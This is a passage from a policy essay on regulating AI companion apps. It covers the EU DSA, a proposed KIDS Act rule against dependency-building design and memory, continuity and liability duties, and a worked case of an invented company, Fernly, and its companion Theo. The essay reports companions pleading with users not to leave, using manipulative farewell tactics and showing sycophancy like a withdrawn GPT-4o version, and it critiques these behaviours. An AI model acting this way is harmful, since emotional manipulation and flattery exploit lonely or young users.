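Most companions probably fall outside these rules. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, but conversations with a companion are private. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025), in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, wrote that the DSA had so far left standalone chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone". Character.AI is more likely to qualify as a platform than most, since its users publish characters for one another. However, the strongest duties apply only to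 services that the Commission has designated, which normally need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Character.AI has about 12 million worldwide.

A researcher would have a better chance of getting data about a chatbot inside a social network. Snapchat is a designated platform, so a researcher could plausibly request data to study the risks that its chatbot, My AI, poses to teenagers. An assistant that searches the web may count as a search engine, but the researcher would still have to connect the request to the designated service. A researcher might therefore get data about a chatbot that a teenager tries between messages to friends, but none about the companion app that the same teenager uses every night.

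### Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission published a proposal that would cover AI companions directly. Its stated aim is to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems (European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

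Article 14 applies to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) sees this as a shift from regulating what a chatbot says to regulating how a company designs the interaction. The protections would apply by default until the provider established that a user was over 18. So Nadia, an adult, would presumably get the children's version of Theo until Fernly checked her age.

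The word "likely" would let an inspector act on a risky design without first finding a child who had become dependent. But somebody still has to predict which designs are risky. Roeingh's examples of the grey area include a companion that gets upset when a child leaves, one that presents itself as irreplaceable and one that pulls the child away from other people. An outsider could test for the first with a goodbye audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues. The last might take months of conversation to appear, and a design that is harmless for a 17-year-old might affect a 10-year-old differently.

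Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, although training can make a model warm and agreeable even without instructions to be. I don't think this exempts operators, since the duty covers a system's behaviour whatever its source. But nobody would specifically have to examine the rewards that produced the behaviour, and an operator might add a line to the instructions without addressing the cause.

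Providers would have to assess these risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A company within those limits can still reach a great many children with a companion app. The exemption sensibly spares small companies paperwork, but it would also remove the monitoring meant to catch value drift, which an assessment before release can't detect, and dependence, which takes time to develop.

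Providers would do both the assessment and the monitoring themselves. Article 34 would extend the existing powers of the AI Act's supervisors to companions and chatbots, while the DSA's supervisors would deal with social media and app stores. This avoids creating a new institution, but it suggests that companions would not automatically come under the DSA's rules on researcher access. Independent researchers would still have to rely on test accounts and donated chats.

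The proposal would also give parents a role by allowing children under 13 to use AI companions only through tools that let parents enable and control access. It would generally bar those children from having social media accounts at all. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions how much parents can do, citing a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%. About 16% of that age group regularly used AI companions. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with generative AI. Parents can't supervise an app they don't know about, but keeping it locked until they enabled it would at least bring it to their attention.

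### Forgetting what a child said yesterday

The most unusual part of Article 14 restricts the memory store. By default, a companion would not be allowed to use information from a minor's previous interactions, or any analysis based on them, in later conversations. The Commission reasons that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A companion that remembers a child's argument with a friend, favourite song and fear of the dark can seem to know the child, and is harder to leave.

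Outsiders could test this rule without the operator's help. An auditor could tell a companion that her rabbit is called Biscuit, then open a new conversation the next day and ask for the rabbit's name. The rule would also make other tests more representative, because a companion that does not use a child's history should respond to the child much as it responds to a new test account.

It is less clear where one interaction ends and the next begins. If a child never opens a new chat, the companion might retain weeks of conversation. An operator could technically comply with the rule by encouraging children to keep one conversation going.

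Roeingh raises a more serious objection. Suppose a boy tells his companion on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks for help writing a note to go with a guitar he is giving to a friend. The request is alarming in light of Monday's conversation, but without that context, a helpful companion would write a nice note.

Article 14 partly addresses this by allowing a system to use earlier information where safety requires it. The operator could store Monday's disclosure where only the safety filter can use it. On Tuesday the filter would treat the request more cautiously and might offer a helpline, but the character still couldn't use the boy's other secrets to seem closer to him.

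But the exception works only if the software recognises the danger in time to save what the child said. If the boy had said on Monday that everyone would be better off without him, and the filter had taken this for ordinary gloom, the system might have no record of it on Tuesday. Operators could respond by keeping more of what children say as a precaution, but that would create the store of sensitive information that the rule is meant to prevent. An inspector would then need to see what they kept and which parts of the service could read it.

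### Which layers each regime reaches

The table shows who could look at each layer, and when. The last column describes a proposal.

| Layer | US state laws | FTC | China | EU law in force | Proposed KIDS Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona and instructions | Lawyers and attorneys general, usually after harm | The FTC, when it demands answers or documents | Officials, if they inspect | Authorities, if they investigate | The provider before and after release; authorities, if they investigate |
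| Memory store and chats | Lawyers and attorneys general, usually after harm | The FTC, on how companies handle messages | Users can copy their data during use | Users can request their own data; vetted researchers, on designated platforms | Anyone can test the default limit during use |
| Safety filters and routing | The public, through some crisis protocols and, from 2027, California's yearly figures | The FTC, through documents on safeguards | Officials, if they inspect | Authorities, if they investigate | The provider before and after release; authorities, if they investigate |
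| Model and training | Lawyers and attorneys general, usually after harm | The FTC, when it demands answers or documents | Officials, before release and during use | The AI Office, for general-purpose models | No express duty on training |
| Cloud, app stores and payments | Only through a lawsuit or investigation | The FTC, if it asks | No duty specific to companions | No duty specific to companions | App stores have duties of their own, but nobody checks what a companion relies on |
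| Money and plans for closure | Only through a lawsuit or investigation | The FTC, on how companies earn money from users | Users get notice of an ending | No duty specific to companions | No duty |

Many of the powers in the table matter only if somebody decides to use them. Few inspections are routine. California will publish referral counts once a year, China assesses many services before release, and the EU's largest platforms have annual audits, which don't cover most AI companions. Outsiders have learned far more about Character.AI's finances and chat archive from its bankruptcy, where the court also appointed a privacy ombudsman, than they would have from any of these inspections.

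None of the laws covered here routinely gives outsiders access to a companion's standing instructions, the rules for selecting its memories, or its safety filter's thresholds and routing. None provides for regular checks on whether the service could replace a supplier or pay for an orderly closure. The model gets more scrutiny, mostly before release or when an authority opens an investigation, but nobody outside the company has to compare each new version with the last.

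## Should companion services be governed as infrastructure?

An inspector who could see every layer of a companion service would still need to know what to require of the company. There are at least five answers: keep companions running or close them properly, make companies pay for harm, stop users from becoming dependent, give users control, or mostly leave the services alone. Calling companions infrastructure seems to favour keeping them running, because people expect a water company to keep its service running.

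Two situations help to compare these positions. In one, Fernly, the invented company behind Theo, runs out of money. In the other, Fernly discovers that Theo pleads with people to stay when they say goodnight, and decides to change his character. Character.AI has faced versions of both. In 2025 it ended open-ended chat for minors, and it described the restrictions as "extraordinary steps", according to Giella. It went bankrupt in 2026.

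### Keep the service running, or close it properly

Eom and colleagues conclude from their interviews that "responsibility runs inversely to control". The company controls whether a relationship can continue, and the user bears the loss when it doesn't. Eom and colleagues want governance to address continuity and data transfer between services, and suggest looking at how companies notify users of major model changes and how users can appeal against disruptive safety measures. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests insurance schemes and obligations to open-source a companion's code.

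Utilities offer a model for such duties. A water company can't simply stop supplying a street, and when an energy supplier fails in Britain, the regulator can appoint another to take over its customers. The best argument for treating companions similarly is that companies like Replika sell a lasting relationship. Eom and colleagues point out that users must keep paying to keep access to it. A company that charges every month for such a relationship should have to plan for how the relationship will end.

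Advance notice also seems to help. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than those who weren't. The difference was greatest for the most attached participants. The experiment doesn't show how much notice would help someone losing a companion after two years, but that person would probably need it at least as much.

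The strongest objection is that a duty to keep a service running can make a harmful one harder to shut down. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the 42 attorneys general who opposed Character.AI's sale argued that the chatbot service itself appears to break their states' laws against unfair and deceptive practices. If they are right, a regulator who guaranteed the service's survival would have protected an unlawful business.

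### Make the company answer for harm

A duty of care would require companies to take precautions against harm they could reasonably foresee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose one to protect minors, with safety tests, published results and the courts as a last resort. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and says large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

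A general duty of care spares legislators from having to list every harmful behaviour in advance. A ban on making users feel guilty for leaving would not cover "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people chatting longest in the farewell experiment. A company with a duty of care would have to look for such tactics itself.

*AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), a commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School, proposes holding companions to the standards of the human role they perform. For example, the makers of an AI that offers therapy would have to meet the licensing rules for therapists. Good therapists prepare their clients for an ending and refer them elsewhere, so the proposal could also provide some continuity. But it works best where the role already has standards, and many companions act as friends or partners, who aren't licensed.

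The main weakness of liability is that it may lead companies to avoid vulnerable people instead of helping them. An alarming transcript is much easier to find than proof that a companion caused someone's death. Fernly's lawyers might therefore want Theo to end the conversation whenever Nadia says she feels hopeless, which could reduce Fernly's legal risk but leave her alone when she most needs support.

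### Stop dependence from forming

China forbids operators from inducing emotional dependence, and the European Commission has proposed a similar rule to protect minors. Poonsiriwong and colleagues address the problem through design, with companions that are openly transitional and have a built-in ending.

The case for prevention is that once someone depends on a companion, the company can hardly change, sell or close it without hurting them. Prevention also partly answers the objection that adults can choose for themselves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* distinguishes what people want now from what they want for themselves. Its example is giving a cigarette to a smoker who craves one but also wants to quit. Someone may want another hour with a companion tonight and also want to be the kind of person who sees friends.

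Poonsiriwong and colleagues themselves raise the best objection, which is that some people turn to companions because human relationships feel out of reach, so designing for transition "assumes destinations that may not exist for all users". A rule against dependence may leave a housebound widower without company in the evening. Yuan and colleagues found people on RedNote disputing how the authorities defined risky relationships and whether the restrictions were proportionate.

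### Give users the controls

This position comes mostly from users. They want to export a companion, move it to another service or run it on their own computer. At least two of the 20 people Eom and colleagues interviewed ran models locally.

User control means regulators don't have to judge whether Nadia's relationship is good for her. It also gives her more security than any company's promise could, because nobody can remotely retire a model she keeps on her own machine.

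Running a companion model locally is probably harder for someone who is grieving, ill or 80 years old. Eom and colleagues recruited from forums for companion enthusiasts, and even there the more technically skilled users were the ones who ran local models. A home-built companion may also lack a safety filter or helpline message, and it has no operator to notice if it starts encouraging a delusion.

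### Leave most of it alone

Ambrose (2026) argues for restraint in regulating chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states by August 2026 and argues that many repeat the mistakes of social media regulation. Ambrose proposes instead that parents be able to set a "child flag" once on a device, which would tell apps that the user is underage. Ambrose also supports better parental controls, disclosure of paid content, standards for AI that provides licensed professional services, and measures for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, but opposes bans for all minors, mandatory time limits, age checks for everyone and the "addiction" narrative.

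The best argument against broad rules is that they have definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits. To check every user's age, for example, a company may have to collect identity documents from adults whose most private conversations it already holds. Ambrose writes about children, but the case for leaving people alone is usually stronger for adults.

Transparency, however, only helps people who can act on what they learn. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed recognized being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT ("I am not blind. I see that I am"), but recognizing it hadn't ended the dependence. Ambrose also doubts that warning labels educate users. That leaves restraint relying heavily on parents, which is unlikely to help Nadia because she is an adult.

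### Fernly runs out of money

Fernly has cash for seven months and no plan for closing. Under a policy of restraint, it could keep this to itself and switch Theo off on the day the money ran out. A transparency rule could make it publish its reserves, but some subscribers would then cancel, which might reduce the seven months to five and prompt more to cancel, as in a bank run. Fernly should report its reserves to a regulator in confidence and tell users once closure becomes likely.

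If a duty of care covered adults, a court might well find that Fernly should have foreseen the distress a sudden closure would cause. But by then Fernly would have no money left to pay damages, and Nadia would be one creditor among many. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer would have a reason to ask about the closure plan beforehand.

Lawsuits can also contribute to a company's failure. Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company also blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

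A rule against dependence might mean fewer people were badly hurt when Fernly closed, but it would do nothing for those already attached. User control would let Nadia take her chats and notes but not the model, because Fernly rents it from supplier A and has no right to give it away. Requiring Fernly to open-source its code would therefore not cover the model, which most affects how Theo talks. Character.AI might have more of its own to release, but it trained its models on users' conversations, and publishing those models could expose what people wrote.

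Continuity duties address this situation most directly, and an orderly closure needn't cost much. At Character.AI's rate, 60 days of computing during a closure would cost about $1 per user. If one companion company in ten failed each year, an insurance scheme would need to collect about 10 cents per user per year, plus its own expenses. It would also need a reserve, because several companies could fail together if a shared supplier raised its prices.

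Two months would give people time to save their records and say goodbye. Another company would have to take over from Fernly to keep Theo going, and the comparison with utilities is weaker here. A new electricity supplier delivers the same electricity through the same wires, but Theo's new owner would need the model, the instructions and the memory store, and even then Nadia might not recognise him.

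Character.AI found a successor through an auction. In its October warning to users, *An Update on Character.ai*, the company also said they could export or delete their data, and linked to sources of support. The notice was decent, though it gave no closing date. The terms of the sale were more worrying. The attorneys general objected that the November contract didn't require the buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data, and that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court and users hadn't.

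A regulator choosing a successor could put safety first, while an auction mostly rewards the highest offer. A bidder who planned to exploit lonely users could expect to earn more from them and so could afford to bid more, though there is no public evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans this. Continuity duties should therefore include a test of the new operator's fitness, and closure should remain an option if nobody passes.

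A public companion service could act as a last resort. The Bennett School commentary mentions the UK Council for Psychotherapy's argument that governments should invest in public AI companions to take pressure off health services. But people might not want the state to store their intimate conversations, and a budget cut could end a public companion too.

### Fernly makes Theo safer

Fernly now wants to stop Theo from pleading. Some users will be glad, but others will find him colder. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues described being moved into OpenAI's safety system mid-conversation: "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling." Another accepted intervention over suicide but opposed guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". A third preferred the fixed banners in Google's Gemini, which added a caveat without changing the tone of the reply. All three were still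 invested in their companions, and people who had left after a bad experience might have asked for stricter safeguards.

A strict duty of continuity would do harm by delaying urgent safety changes. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025. If it had been required to give users 60 days' notice, it would have had to keep flattering them until late June. The duty therefore needs an exception for such changes, but companies would then be tempted to describe every change as urgent. One interviewee already suspected OpenAI of presenting a cost-cutting redesign as concern for its users. A reasonable compromise would let Fernly act at once but require it to show its evidence to an auditor soon afterwards, and fine it if the evidence was poor. A fine would be better than forcing Fernly to restore the old Theo, because restoring it might put users through the loss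 twice.

A duty of care is hard to apply here, because Fernly can foresee that the pleading will hurt some people and that the change will hurt others. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* helps here because it defines harm by comparing people's lives with how they would have gone without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. If Fernly had designed Theo responsibly, Nadia would never have become attached to the version she is about to lose. Her distress is therefore partly a result of the original design, which makes it a poor reason to keep that design. Fernly still owes her care in how it makes the change, starting with a plain explanation from the company rather than from Theo.

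A rule against dependence would require the change and could cause the loss it was meant to prevent. Regulators could apply the rule only to new accounts, but then the pleading would continue for the people it had already affected most. A better approach would separate the tactic from the rest of the character. Fernly could stop the pleading for everyone immediately and keep Theo's nickname for Nadia, his jokes and his memory of her sister. This won't work for some characters, because a user may have chosen a jealous lover for the jealousy.

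If users could instead refuse the update, the people the old version was worst for would probably be the most likely to keep it. If 5% of users are very susceptible to pleading, and 80% of them refuse the update compared with 10% of other users, susceptible people will make up about 30% of those who keep the old Theo.

Restraint has an advantage here, because Fernly could fix Theo without asking anyone's permission. But it could also bring back the pleading next spring if subscriptions fell, and outsiders might never find out.

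Much of the conflict between continuity and safety comes from treating continuity as a duty to preserve a character. Fernly could have a duty to give Nadia notice of an ending, her records and a funded closing period without having to keep Theo unchanged.

### Does the word "infrastructure" do any work?

Most of these arguments work just as well without calling companion services infrastructure. A duty of care is based on foreseeable harm, and toy makers can have one too. Rules against dependence are based on a companion's effects on a person, and export rights resemble other consumer rights. Only continuity duties seem to need the idea of infrastructure, and even those could be justified in other terms. Yuan and colleagues use "infrastructural dependence" to mean a relationship's reliance on systems its users don't fully control. Eom and colleagues take up the term "intimate infrastructure"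 from earlier scholars to describe how platforms organise the conditions for intimacy. In both cases, the reason for protecting users is that they rely on something they can neither control nor easily replace.

Calling companions infrastructure can also mislead, because the word has two meanings. For Star and Ruhleder, infrastructure is whatever a group's activities depend on, including paper sizes and blackboards. In politics, it usually means something so essential that the state should guarantee it. A companion may well be infrastructure in the first sense, but that sense is too broad to justify regulation by itself. A company might welcome the confusion, because calling its service "essential infrastructure" suggests that governments should rescue it.

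Utilities are usually regulated because customers normally can't choose between providers, as with water mains, and that reason doesn't fit companion services very well either. Nadia can choose among many companion apps, but only Fernly has Theo, so their shared history is what ties her to it. Better exports might loosen that tie, but a household's dependence on its water main is physical and has no similar remedy.

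The term "infrastructure" is more useful for deciding what to examine than for justifying a legal duty. The Bennett School commentary calls AI "a presence in the foreground" and concentrates on how companions treat people. An inspector who took only that view could spend a month studying how Theo treats users without learning that Fernly had cash for seven more months. Thinking of the service as infrastructure prompts questions about money, suppliers and forgotten programs. The answers may reveal a problem, but the harm still has to justify any legal duty.

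### Infrastructure for some and entertainment for others

One person may need a companion app every night while another uses the same app for fun. In a UK survey of 750 people, cited in the Bennett School commentary, nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, and one in 50 had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person.

Lawmakers who set a threshold for regulating companion services should base it on the number of dependent users, not their share of all users. Regulating only services where a large share of users are dependent would miss most of the people concerned. If 30% of a small app's 100,000 users were strongly attached to their companions, that would be 30,000 people. The share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of heightened attachment was only 0.15%, but that came to more than a million people. Eom and colleagues also observe that companionship is incidental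 to a general assistant, so its operator may disrupt relationships through routine management.

Sorting the users themselves would be worse, because Fernly would have to work out who was dependent, and many people couldn't say even if asked. It makes more sense to give everyone the cheap protections, such as notice, a working export and a funded closing period, since someone who uses Theo only for jokes can ignore the notice.

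More expensive help, such as a call from a trained person before a companion service closes, could go to anyone who asked for it. Electricity companies in Britain already do something similar. They keep a register of customers who may need extra help in a power cut, including people who rely on medical equipment at home, and customers can sign themselves up. Nearly everyone needs electricity, but a power cut that only inconveniences most households can kill someone on a ventilator.

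A register of people who would struggle without their companion would need much stronger protection than a register of people vulnerable to power cuts. Like Character.AI's risk scores, a list of the loneliest customers could be valuable to a buyer who wanted to exploit them. Someone other than the operator should keep the register, and it should never be sold.
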